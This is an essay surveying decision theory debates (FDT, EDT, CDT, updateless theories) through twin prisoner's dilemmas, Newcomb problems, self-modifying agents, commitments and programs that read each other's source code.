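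According to the post, FDT becomes an updateless form of EDT if we repair it by asking what you would expect the other algorithm to return if you learned what yours returned. Suppose a predictor checks only for a gene that is common among people who take both boxes. Learning that your algorithm takes one box would make you expect to lack the gene and to find the money, so you would take one box under the repaired theory. FDT was supposed to recommend taking both, as it does with eye color.

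Restricting the repair to other algorithms would exclude genes, but the problem returns if we add an algorithm that checks for the gene and acts on the result. The post concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as telling similar jokes, and does not depend on how often the final decisions match, and that such a measure probably does not exist.

This is the gap that Soares and Levinstein acknowledged. For approximate copies, they offer only the statement that the outputs "should" vary together.

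Even with exact copies, it can be unclear what counts as the same function. The post quotes an argument from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* about a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same in both places, the calculators compute different things, but if it means the opposite there, they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill holds that there are only two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them.

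A commenter gave a good answer to this. Suppose Alice is a program in a red room, written in the programming language C. Bob is a program in a blue room, written in a version of C with capital and small letters swapped. Alice supposes that her program cooperates and considers the record of steps by which it would do so. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record, it is still valid, so her program also cooperates in a blue room. She can prove that translating between the two languages never changes what a program does. So if she cooperates, Bob does too, and by the same reasoning, if she defects, so does he. Alice doesn't have to settle whether the two programs are the same algorithm, only what she can infer from her output before she knows what it is.

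Relabeling accounts for differences in notation and in the color of the walls, but not for differences in approximation. If Alice samples 900 possibilities and Bob samples 1,000, she cannot relabel her record to get his. She might still think he will probably agree with her, but that judgment relies on a conditional probability of the kind EDT uses.

Another exchange concerns two predictors who always make the same predictions. One checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The other simulates each person and is wrong about exactly the same people. Bentham's Bulldog says that an FDT agent takes both boxes against the gene-checker and one box against the simulator, and finds it absurd that the method should matter when the predictions are the same. A commenter replied that an FDT agent takes both boxes in both cases. On this view, if the simulation always agrees with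 the gene, its result does not vary with what FDT recommends, so the agent has no control over it. The reply seems correct. It also means that Alice needs to know what a simulation's result depends on, not only that someone has simulated her.

Other commenters argued that causal theories are no better off. Lewis evaluated an act by the closest possible world in which the agent performs it, and what makes a world the closest is open to question. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered part of this by quoting the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who says that a causal decision theorist considering taking one box can suppose that her decision function also returns that act, so she need not imagine anything impossible. Causal theories also have the advantage that experiments can test causal claims, which neither side mentions.

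### A separate variable for the decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes this advantage precise. In an ordinary causal graph, each node is a variable, such as Alice's act, and arrows run from causes to effects. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for an act is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does on each observation she might make.

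A rule here maps evidence to acts, so it depends on E, D and the utility function together. Agents with the same D can therefore have different rules because they form beliefs differently or want different things. If the differences between two agents' procedures always cancel out, the agents have the same rule.

MacDermott and colleagues consider twins, Alice and Bob, whose identical source code compiles into the same rule for both. Each twin can find out what the rule does only by deciding. They represent this situation with two graphs. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause of both rules, and changing the result of compiling Alice's copy does not change Bob's. In the logical graph, changing Alice's rule means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from her rule to Bob's.

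They then classify theories by whether the agent conditions on a choice, sets it in a physical graph, or sets it in a logical graph. They also separate *updateful* theories, which choose an act in light of what the agent has observed, from *updateless* ones, which choose a whole rule, as UDT does. This gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb with transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
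|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| **CDT** | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | one box | one box | defect |
| **FDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT chooses a rule, as FDT does, and agrees with FDT about both kinds of box. It still defects against a twin because the physical graph has no arrow between its rule and the twin's. Choosing a rule instead of an act is therefore not enough for cooperation, and FDT cooperates because its graph includes that arrow.

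According to MacDermott and colleagues, nobody yet knows how an FDT agent would discover such an arrow. An EDT agent can learn her probabilities by watching similar agents in the same situation, and a CDT agent can in principle learn hers from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents. An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if her code compiled differently wherever it exists, and she could not learn this from any known observation or experiment. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and think that solving it would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. An FDT agent can draw the arrow without data when dealing with exact copies, but she has no method for deciding whether to draw it when the copies are approximate.

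They suggest that updateless EDT is probably a good enough substitute, since it needs only probabilities that can be learned from observation. It even gives the same answer as FDT to the termite letter. Let t be the probability of termites. A homeowner whose rule is to pay gets the letter only if there are no termites, so she expects to lose $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t). If her rule is to refuse, she expects to lose $1,000,000t. Her rule is no evidence about the termites, so t is the same in both cases and she refuses.

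The gene is still a problem for this substitute if having it is evidence about a person's rule and not just about a single act. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateless EDT and FDT seem to disagree only about problems of this sort, which philosophers doubt are well defined. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant similarly said that updateless EDT and CDT differ only for agents who are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, because ideal ones can use the tickle defence. He added that all agents fall short of that ideal.

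### Players who want different things

Alice and Bob have so far had mirror-image payoffs. A LessWrong discussion contains a game designed to remove this symmetry. Each player picks 0 or 1. If x₁ and x₂ are their choices, player 1 gets 9x₂ − x₁ and player 2 gets 10x₁ − x₂:

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 0** | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
| **Player 1 picks 1** | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

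Picking 1 lowers a player's own payoff by 1 unit and raises the other player's by 9 or 10, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which picking 1 means cooperating. Both players prefer the result when both pick 1 (payoffs of 8 and 9) to the result when both pick 0 (payoffs of 0 and 0), but each does better by picking 0 whatever the other picks.

Suppose both players run the same D, so player 1 computes D(b₁, u₁) and player 2 computes D(b₂, u₂). D can return different acts because their utility functions differ, just as it can when their beliefs differ. For example, if both are EDT agents, player 1 gains 9Δ by cooperating and gives up 1, so she cooperates if Δ is above 1/9. Player 2 cooperates if Δ is above 1/10. If both put Δ at 0.105, player 2 cooperates and player 1 defects, although they apply the same rule correctly and agree about how closely their choices are linked.

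The gap between these thresholds is small, so two EDT agents who expect a fairly strong correlation will both cooperate. The case is harder for an FDT agent, because her output and the other player's are now two distinct logical facts. As one commenter put it, we could assume that the two facts are similar enough to change together, or different enough for one to stay fixed when we change the other. She cooperates under the first assumption and defects under the second, and FDT has no rule for choosing between them.

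Working out the other player's choice directly may not help. The person who proposed the game pointed out that if player 1 has to simulate player 2 to evaluate an act, and player 2 has to simulate player 1, neither simulation ever finishes. Another participant replied that one can list the four outcomes without simulating anybody. That is true, but the list doesn't include the probabilities a player needs to choose.

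*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* offers a remedy for ideal reasoners. Each player chooses a policy that specifies what to pick as player 1 and what to pick as player 2, as if she did not yet know which role she would have. Both players now face the same problem with the same inputs, so if they share D, they will choose the same policy. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi similarly proposed judging social arrangements as if one did not know one's own place in them.

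Let *a* be the choice the policy makes as player 1 and *b* the choice it makes as player 2. With an even chance of each role, the policy is worth

½(9b − a) + ½(10a − b) = 4.5a + 4b.

Cooperating in both roles is worth 8.5, cooperating only as player 1 is worth 4.5, cooperating only as player 2 is worth 4, and never cooperating is worth 0. Both players therefore adopt the policy of cooperating in both roles.

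This works well if the payoffs are amounts of money and each player simply wants money. The players then have the same goal and differ only in their circumstances, so one utility function covers both roles. If they want different things, the calculation adds one player's utility to another's, and the units are arbitrary. Dividing all of player 2's payoffs by 20 leaves her preferences exactly as they were, but the value of the policy becomes

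½(9b − a) + ½(0.5a − 0.05b) = −0.25a + 4.475b.

The best policy is now to cooperate only as player 2. Player 1 gets 9 and player 2 loses by taking part. The players can restore mutual cooperation only if they agree on how to compare their utilities, and decision theory alone does not provide a way to do so. One critic of FDT complains that extending it to asymmetric games in this way amounts to requiring altruism among all FDT agents.

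A player must also be willing to choose as if she might have had the other role. If Alice knows she was always going to be player 1, she may see no reason to give weight to what she would have received as player 2. According to the post, asymmetry will probably make cooperation harder for agents who only approximate the ideal, under both the causal and conditional versions. The post also discusses extending the remedy to differences in computing power, so that each player chooses as if she might have been the weaker one. The stronger player would then have to leave some of her computing power unused, which the post suggests she probably would not want to do.

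## Whether one of two identical agents can change its reasoning alone

Suppose again that Alice and Bob are exact copies with mirror-image goals and the same evidence, and that both are deterministic programs. They will make the same choice, as followers of EDT, CDT and FDT all accept. The theories disagree about whether Alice, while deciding, should consider a case in which she acts differently from Bob. People new to the twin dilemma often hope that Alice could reason as Bob does for most of her deliberation and then diverge from him.

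### What an agent might change while deliberating

Alice could change her action, her action-selecting procedure D, or her belief-forming procedure E. Suppose she leans toward cooperating, reconsiders, and defects. She has changed her mind about what to do, but she may have used the same D throughout, because a procedure can favor one act partway through and then select another.

Changing D is more drastic. Alice might begin by comparing the acts as EDT requires, remember Lewis's argument for defecting, and finish the comparison as CDT requires. She could also keep D and change E. If she demands much better evidence before believing that anyone is her copy, her estimate of Δ might fall from 1 to 0.4. An EDT agent would then defect in the standard game.

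Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that an FDT agent imagines her current decision process reaching a different conclusion, not herself using a different process. When Alice and Bob both run FDT and Alice imagines FDT returning "defect", Bob also defects in the scenario she imagines. If she instead imagined herself running CDT, nothing would follow about Bob, because he would still be running FDT.

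### The plan to defect at the last step

Suppose Alice plans to reason like her twin, Bob, up to the last step and then defect. If this worked, she would get 3 and Bob would get 0.

To see why it fails, let sₜ be the complete state of Alice's program after t steps. It includes her beliefs, her notes, any plans she has made, and the current versions of her E and D. A fixed rule F takes each state to the next:

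sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ)

Bob's program has the same F and starts in the same state s₀, so after one step both programs are in the state F(s₀). The same argument applies to each later step, so their states match for as long as they run. New evidence doesn't change this if it reaches both programs at the same step.

Alice's plan is part of her state. If it appears in her notes at step 40, it appears in Bob's then too. If the programs run for 100 steps, both are in the state s₉₉ just before the end, and F(s₉₉) determines what each does. If the plan makes Alice defect, it makes Bob defect too, and each gets 1.

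A more elaborate plan fails for the same reason. At step 60, Alice might realize that Bob has had her idea and decide to cooperate after all. At step 80, she might decide to take advantage of his decision to cooperate. Bob does both at the same steps.

The argument also covers changes to the procedures themselves. The current versions of E and D are part of the state, so if F replaces EDT with CDT at step 70, it does so in both programs. Buhler required that neither player be able to change their belief-forming procedure alone. Deterministic copies with the same evidence meet this requirement once the game has begun, though an agent who rewrites herself before the game may no longer be a copy.

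The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the argument by imagining two deterministic copies of an AI system in separate simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. He offers them ten million dollars if they write different things, but they will fail whatever they try. Because the copies have a strong incentive to differ, their matching can't be explained by a lack of effort, as one might suspect of players in the prisoner's dilemma.

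This argument shows only that Alice will not get 3, not that she should cooperate. A CDT agent can accept every step, expect to get 1, and defect.

### How a change can happen on one side only

Two copies can diverge if they receive different evidence, if chance affects them separately, or if something outside the program interferes with one of them.

Suppose Alice wears a blue hat and Bob a red one. If their shared program contains the rule "defect if your hat is blue, and otherwise cooperate", the same rule leads them to different acts, and Alice gets 3 while Bob gets 0. But it is a poor rule for an agent who does not yet know the color of her hat, because an even chance of 3 or 0 is worth 1.5 on average, and cooperating in either hat is worth 2. If a lone defector got 5, the rule would be worth 2.5. A UDT agent would then adopt it and follow it even after seeing that her hat was red. An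 EDT agent who saw a red hat, and was sure that the player in blue would defect regardless, would also defect.

Unlike with hats, it is hard to tell whether D responds to most differences in evidence. Carlsmith imagines a light that signals to one copy that the other has already chosen. Some people who would otherwise cooperate might defect on seeing it, because they conclude that nothing can now affect the other's choice. Alice would have to judge whether a copy who saw no light made the same choice she is about to make. If she learned what Bob had done, for example that he had cooperated, she could defect without contradiction, provided that Bob had not learned the same about her.

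In a 2017 conversation on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares gives the everyday example of a dieter who would like to break their diet today and have their future selves keep to it. Soares regards this as a dilemma between twins, because the future selves will reason in much the same way as today's self. But tomorrow's self will know whether today's self broke the diet, and might react by trying harder or by giving up. The dieter's selves are therefore less closely linked than two programs with identical inputs.

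One agent could try to make its whiteboard differ from the other's by flipping a coin and writing down the result. This works only if the coin is outside the shared program, because a random-number generator inside it would start from the same state in both copies and produce the same numbers.

Suppose each copy has its own independent source of randomness, and both defect with probability r. Each then expects 2 − r in the standard game, so the best r is 0, as Hofstadter found. Randomizing sometimes lets Alice defect alone and get 3, but she cooperates alone and gets 0 just as often. The average of the two is 1.5, less than the 2 she gets when both cooperate.

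If defecting alone pays 5, the expected payoff becomes

2(1 − r)² + 5r(1 − r) + r² = 2 + r − 2r²,

which is greatest when r is 1/4. Each copy then expects 2.125, slightly more than from certain cooperation. In this family of games, randomizing helps whenever a lone defector gets more than 4, because the average of that payoff and 0 is then more than 2.

Alice must still be willing to act on her draw. Suppose r is 1/4 and she draws "cooperate". If she follows EDT, she reasons that Bob has a 3/4 chance of having the same draw and, if he does, will respond to it as she does. Obeying is worth 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If she disobeys, Bob defects whichever draw he has, so she gets 1. She therefore obeys. She also obeys if she draws "defect", because defecting is then worth 4 to her and cooperating 2. A CDT agent who thinks Bob will obey his own draw puts his chance of cooperating at 3/4 whatever she does.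 When she draws "cooperate", cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 4, so she defects. Bob does the same, and the policy fails.

Identical reasoners who randomize do not always face this conflict between plan and act. Suppose a forgetful driver passes two intersections that he cannot tell apart. He gets 0 if he leaves the road at the first, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. If he continues with probability q at each, his expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q², so his best plan is to set q at 2/3. *The Forgetful Passenger* recounts Aumann, Hart and Perry's argument that the best decision when he plans is also best when he acts.

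This holds even if the driver treats what he does at the other intersection as fixed. With q at 2/3, he should think the chance that he is at the first intersection is 3/5. Continuing gains him 2 on average if he is at the first and loses him 3 if he is at the second. The expected gain (3/5 × 2) equals the expected loss (2/5 × 3), so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The driver's two selves share one payoff, whereas each twin wants to maximize her own, so causal reasoning can support the best plan for the driver and still undermine it for the twins.

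The commenter in the MIRI conversation suggested treating similar agents in general as random processes. Their acts would come from distributions that shared some parameters, while others could depend on what each agent had learned since the two diverged. Each agent would then have to estimate what the other had learned. Soares thought this approach could cover functional similarity, as long as the distribution could be anything a computer program can generate. He added that agents who model each other this way can get caught in loops.

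Something outside the game might affect only Bob, such as a cosmic ray striking his computer or an engineer editing his code. Suppose that radiation reverses Bob's final act with probability ε and cannot affect Alice's machine. Then p is 1 − ε, q is ε, and Δ is 1 − 2ε, so an EDT agent cooperates if ε is below 1/4. If radiation can instead reverse each player's act independently with probability ε, the players' decisions still match even when their acts differ, and it makes more sense to compare decisions than acts. Deciding to cooperate is worth 2 − ε and deciding to defect is worth 1 + ε, so deciding to cooperate is better if ε is below 1/2.

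Soares argues that such failures cannot settle the dispute. We can divide any imperfect case into a part where the other party reasons correctly about the agent and a part where it makes a mistake. The main theories agree about how to combine the two parts and about what to do if the other party has made a mistake, so they must disagree about what to do when it reasons correctly. Soares says he has written a proof but that no machine has checked it.

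CDT evaluates Alice's act as if an outside intervention had produced it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that drawing a graph in which both acts depend on one decision function would not help a CDT agent. When she sets her own act, she cuts every arrow that leads into it, including the one from the shared function. This would be the right way to work out the consequences if a cosmic ray had set her act, but FDT's supporters object that no cosmic ray is involved when she decides in the ordinary way. Causal decision theorists can reply that cutting the arrows isolates the effects of an act and was never meant to describe how the act comes about.

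### Whether "you" refers to one copy or to both

Carlsmith thinks Alice has a kind of control over Bob. If she wants certain words to appear on his whiteboard, she only has to write them on her own. He distinguishes controlling something in this sense from changing it. Suppose somebody copies Alice's program on Monday and the copies choose on Friday. The program and Friday's inputs already determine the answer. If someone locked away a third copy on Monday and ran it on the same inputs after the game, it would return the same answer. Alice cannot change what the program returns for those inputs between Monday and Friday, but by choosing on Friday she settles what it would have returned all along.

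Carlsmith relies here on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if the past determines what they do. If Alice is free to choose her own act even though Monday's program fixed it, he sees no reason why Bob's act should be beyond her control just because the program fixed that too.

Carlsmith also has an objection to CDT that doesn't depend on the word "control". In his game, each copy either sends the other $1,000,000 or takes $1,000 for itself. Suppose a CDT agent is 99% sure that her copy will take the $1,000. She values cooperating at 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, and defecting at $11,000. But she knows that if she cooperates, she will receive $1,000,000. Carlsmith asks why she should base her choice on $10,000 when she doesn't expect to receive that amount. A causal decision theorist would answer that the figure measures what cooperating would bring about, given her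 uncertainty about a choice it cannot affect. She can still forecast what she would receive if she cooperated, but CDT does not rank acts by that forecast.

Soares agrees with Carlsmith that Alice should cooperate but thinks Carlsmith describes the situation badly. Soares holds that if two copies have seen exactly the same things, no further fact determines which of them is really you, and "you" refers to both until they see something different. On this view, one person is acting in two places, rather than one copy controlling the other from a distance.

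On this view, players can share a decision algorithm without sharing a whole mind. Soares imagines that he and Carlsmith are playing a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate or settle for a hare if they hunt separately. Both players recognize the game, do the same short calculation, and act on the result. The calculation determines both choices without either player controlling the other. If they were also offered a bonus for drawing identical pictures, they would probably fail to earn it, because what each of them draws depends on much more of his personality. One player can therefore change his choice alone when it depends on such details, even if he cannot do so in a simple game.

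Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his full self. If a squid-like creature ten light-years away ran his decision algorithm, he would still feel that he was controlling something other than himself. He also asked Soares whether people control the output of their own algorithms. Soares said the algorithm controls the person, since he cannot make his algorithm choose an option that it ranks lower. He granted that someone still torn between decision theories brings more of their character to the choice, which makes the person and the algorithm harder to separate. Carlsmith suspected that they would soon disagree only about the best way to talk.

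He may be right, because the choice of pronoun does not determine what Alice should do. If "you" refers to both copies and you want to maximize their total, cooperating is best even according to CDT. In the standard game, it raises the total from 3 to 4 if the other copy cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the other defects. But Carlsmith specifies that each copy wants money only for itself. To justify cooperation in that case, Soares must also claim that when you imagine acting differently, you should imagine both copies acting differently. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes this claim without any theory of personal identity. It describes a reasoner who treats her decision as controlling both agents because identical algorithms produce identical outputs.

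Carlsmith is confident that defecting against a deterministic copy is a mistake, but less sure which theory should replace CDT. His confidence also falls as the copies become less exact. Two near-copies who experimented with play money might soon do different things, though they could still match when real money was at stake. He thinks the correlation under the real incentives is the one that matters. He also thinks that someone who cooperates because of an unusual argument about correlation has weaker evidence about what people who have never considered the argument will do.

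### The reply that the twin's act is already fixed

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT against this kind of argument. He imagines a prisoner called Twinky and her clone. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Schwarz says Twinky should confess, for the usual dominance reason that confessing shortens her sentence whatever her clone does. He calls it insane to stay silent, as FDT advises, but admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

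Like other causal decision theorists, he grants that twins who stay silent fare better but denies that this makes silence rational. He thinks a better way to build agents who cooperate is to change what they care about. Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever Twinky does. Silence is never worse for Twinky, but it is strictly better only in the first case. With the payoffs of the standard game, cooperating would be strictly better in both cases. Alice and Bob could then cooperate without treating their choices as linked.

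A commenter on Schwarz's post raised a case that this remedy does not solve. Some aircraft have three identical autopilots whose commands go to a majority vote, so one autopilot's output makes no difference when the other two agree. Schwarz adapted the case to three human pilots with the same data who vote on whether to continue or to divert to a nearer airport. Suppose that they should continue unless a cosmic ray has affected one of them, and that an affected pilot votes to divert. An unaffected pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If she expects unaffected pilots to vote to continue, a disagreement means that a ray has affected one of them, so she should vote to divert. If all three reason this way, they divert on every flight.

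Under EDT, the pilots should vote to continue, which seems sensible. Schwarz called CDT's apparent recommendation "at first glance, perplexing". The pilots already want the same thing, so caring more about one another would not help.

As with the forgetful driver, causal reasoning allows a good outcome if the pilots can randomize. Suppose a ray affects each pilot with probability one in a million, diverting means a loss of 1, and continuing with an affected pilot means a loss of 10. If unaffected pilots vote to divert about nine times in a million, the chance that a split vote comes from a ray is one in ten, so an unaffected pilot has no reason to prefer either vote. But the pilots could also settle on always diverting, since no single vote would change the result, and CDT alone does not lead them to the better arrangement.

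### Supposing that I am a different kind of agent

If Alice's program in fact defects, a decision theory needs an account of what it means to suppose that she cooperates. Soares argues in the MIRI conversation that every deterministic algorithm has to reason about impossible cases. It compares several acts but can return only one, so a complete description of the algorithm is inconsistent with its returning any of the others. In his view, CDT and FDT differ only in which impossible cases the agent should imagine.

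As his remark about taking one box showed, Schwarz denies that CDT has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He thinks only FDT does.

Schwarz gives several reasons why this matters. Mathematicians may suppose that there is a largest prime number, but they do so to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, "FDT recommends two boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million dollars. An agent who made the supposition while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic would also have incoherent probabilities, since arithmetic rules the supposition out. FDT also doesn't specify which of the function's other outputs to hold fixed. If we suppose that the function cooperates in this game, we need to know whether it still gives its usual answers to other problems.

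He therefore asks why FDT doesn't use a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." The supposition could be true, because some possible agents do choose A, and they need not follow FDT.

The suggestion avoids the impossibility, but it doesn't settle what Alice should do. She could suppose that her own program became a cooperating one after the copying. Bob's program would be unaffected, so he would still defect and she would get 0. Or she could suppose that the original was a cooperating program before the copying, in which case both copies would cooperate and she would get 2. Both suppositions are possible. MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar distinction with their physical and logical graphs. FDT's supporters could perhaps give up the false mathematical output, but they would still need a reason to suppose that the change happened before the copying.

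Going back too far also has a drawback. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, the man would probably never have been born. According to Schwarz, following FDT therefore means having children, even though the man already exists and a CDT agent in his place would have none and be happier.

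Commenters objected that the father could have faced the same choice only if his own existence had depended on the grandfather's decision, and that the same would hold for every earlier generation. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some reason to believe that the choices were the same. This answers the charge of contradiction, but the argument still depends heavily on how closely the father's problem resembled the son's. If the father's existence did not depend on his choice, the two men gave FDT different inputs, and its answer for one does not determine its answer for the other.

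### What "I could have done otherwise" means

Suppose the game is over, both copies have defected, and Alice says that she could have cooperated. A causal decision theorist takes this to mean that her act could have differed while everything it did not affect stayed the same. Bob would still have defected, and she would have received 0. Under FDT, it means that the shared function could have returned "cooperate", in which case Bob would have cooperated too and she would have received 2. Schwarz's suggestion can support either answer, depending on whether Alice imagines a different program in one room or in both.

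EDT has no special account of such statements. It compares probabilities conditional on acts that Alice might still perform. Before the game, she could say that she would expect a payoff of 2 if she learned that she had cooperated. Once she is certain that she defected, she assigns probability 0 to having cooperated, so the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that logic alone cannot settle whether the causal or the functional answer is right. If Alice's program is deterministic and defects on these inputs, supposing that she cooperated on them contradicts the description of the program. From that contradiction, one can prove both that Bob would also have cooperated and that he would still have defected. The reader also questioned whether mutual cooperation was ever possible, since only one outcome was consistent with the copied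 program.

That objection is too strong if "on the table" means open as far as Alice can tell. While deliberating, she does not know what her program will return. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both compatible with what she knows, but the outcomes in which only one copy defects are not. A causal decision theorist can accept this too. When he says that Alice would have got 3 by defecting against a cooperative copy, he means that her defection would have had that result with Bob's act held fixed. He does not expect that either of two deterministic copies will actually get 3.

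## Changing the procedure before the game: commitments and readable source code

Alice may be able to change her reasoning before the game, though changing it during the game cannot get her 3 from a deterministic copy. If she rewrites her program before anyone copies it, both copies will inherit the change. Even CDT can then recommend a program that cooperates, because writing it causes both players to cooperate.

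### The successor a CDT agent would build

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a CDT agent who can modify herself at time 1. Somebody copies her at time 2, each copy can modify itself at time 3, and the copies play the standard game at time 4. At time 1, she expects 1 if she keeps her current D, since both copies will defect, and 2 if she replaces it with one that cooperates with her copy. She therefore replaces it.

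If she misses this chance, each copy at time 3 treats the other's program as independent of its own. Switching to cooperation would lower a copy's payoff by 1 whatever the other did, so neither switches, although both still want exactly what the original agent wanted. The advice changes because a modification causes both copies' actions if made at time 1, but only one copy's if made at time 3.

A CDT agent who expects to face many such games has reason to build a successor that handles all of them well, or to turn herself into one. Decision theorists call this successor *Son-of-CDT*. According to the Arbital article *Son of CDT*, it acts as if it controls whatever is both logically correlated with its decisions and causally downstream of its creation.

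Suppose Alice follows CDT and rewrites her own program at noon, before she chooses in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor will examine her program at one o'clock, what she writes affects what he puts in the opaque box. A program that takes one box will get $1,000,000 and a program that takes both will get $1,000, so she writes the first. If he examined her at eleven, the opaque box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes gets $1,000 more either way. Her new program therefore takes one box if the prediction came after noon and both if it came before. But a very good predictor could have foreseen at eleven what she would write at noon and left the opaque box empty, in which case the new program gets only $1,000.

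Soares objects that Son-of-CDT still neglects correlations that existed before the change. For example, if somebody copies Alice at eleven and she rewrites herself at noon, she treats her twin's rewriting as something she cannot affect, so her successor defects against the twin's successor. The twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1. But either successor would cooperate with a copy of itself made that afternoon.

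*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* illustrates the objection with a case called retro blackmail. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he has obtained the code, but before he decides, the system can modify itself so that it will always refuse. If the system would do this, he could work that out from the original code and would not attempt the blackmail.

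A system that follows CDT does not take the opportunity to modify itself. It reasons that the researcher's decision depends on what an instance run from the original code would do, and that modifying itself cannot change this. If that instance declines the modification, the researcher will blackmail the system anyway, and refusing would then cost $50 million more than paying. A system certain of this would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification. No successor that CDT recommends does better here, because the researcher obtained the code before the successor existed.

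As one reader of a LessWrong discussion pointed out, the best successor to CDT depends on what the agent expects to encounter, so the name Son-of-CDT makes the theory sound more definite than it is. If she expected somebody to reward agents who choose the first option alphabetically, she might turn herself into such an agent.

Other theories can lead to the same kind of patch. Soares's *notes on can you control the past* considers an agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem but both when the boxes are transparent. She would do badly in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, where a driver finds her dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. She would keep her money, so the driver leaves her behind. If she foresees this, she will pay to become someone who keeps such bargains, but only with drivers who make their predictions after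 the change.

### Committing early or deciding on the spot

The timing of a commitment also matters to Soares's claim that followers of *logical decision theory* (LDT, a family of theories that includes FDT and UDT) will profit more than others because they cooperate without making arrangements first. He imagines a market that will offer one of two trades with equal probability. In one trade Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other their positions are reversed. They cannot trade with each other. If both always accept, each expects to gain $499,999.50. But once Bob learns that he is the one who will lose a dollar, he will refuse if he follows CDT. If Alice also refuses when she would lose, neither ever gains anything.

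In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni replies that a CDT agent could commit to accepting the offer before the market makes it. A supporter of LDT might answer that Bob does not need to plan ahead, because he can cooperate when the time comes. DiGiovanni responds that if Bob committed to LDT earlier, he did plan ahead, and CDT would have let him commit too. If he decides to follow LDT only now, we need a separate argument that his procedure and Alice's are so entangled that his decision determines hers. The fact that both now consult LDT is not enough, because two agents can follow the same theory using different procedures.

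The demand for a separate argument seems fair. Bob may have just been converted by an argument Alice has never heard, and his conversion doesn't imply that she would accept a losing trade. But DiGiovanni's claim about the earlier commitment needs a qualification. CDT recommends committing only if the commitment affects what Alice does, for instance because she can observe it and has made her own acceptance depend on it. If Bob commits in private, he may simply lose a dollar half the time.

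DiGiovanni makes much the same distinction in an exchange with a reader, and gives *counterfactual mugging* as an example. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would have paid after tails. Committing to pay before the toss is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

so a CDT agent who knows that the predictor will take account of her commitment will make it. An agent who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and who has never committed to anything relevant, just loses $100 by paying. The reader thought that CDT agents who made all the useful commitments would in effect be following LDT. DiGiovanni thinks they would still be following CDT, since they would commit for the sake of the effects and would not pay where a commitment had none.

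A similar question arises for people who have not yet chosen a decision theory. Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron, who cannot foresee what a person will draw but can tell whether they will take one box, because that depends only on a simple decision algorithm. A reader answered that Omicron might know what CDT and LDT each recommend but not which one an undecided person will adopt. In that case, the person's choice of theory is unconnected to what Omicron put in the box, so the prediction gives them no reason to adopt a theory that takes one box.

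### Letting programs read each other

Alice does not need to resemble Bob beforehand if he can respond to her commitments. Suppose each player submits a program to play the standard game, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program for this version of the game that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reviews this earlier work and calls the program CliqueBot. It calls a program that always defects DefectBot.

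When CliqueBot meets another CliqueBot, each compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so both players get 2. When CliqueBot meets DefectBot, the texts differ. CliqueBot defects, DefectBot defects as always, and both players get 1:

| | Bob submits CliqueBot | Bob submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice submits CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice submits DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

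If Bob submits CliqueBot, Alice gets 2 by submitting it as well. His program will defect against any other program, so she would get at most 1 with anything else. Bob is in the same position, so neither can gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that this makes a pair of CliqueBots a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Game theorists call such a pair a *program equilibrium*.

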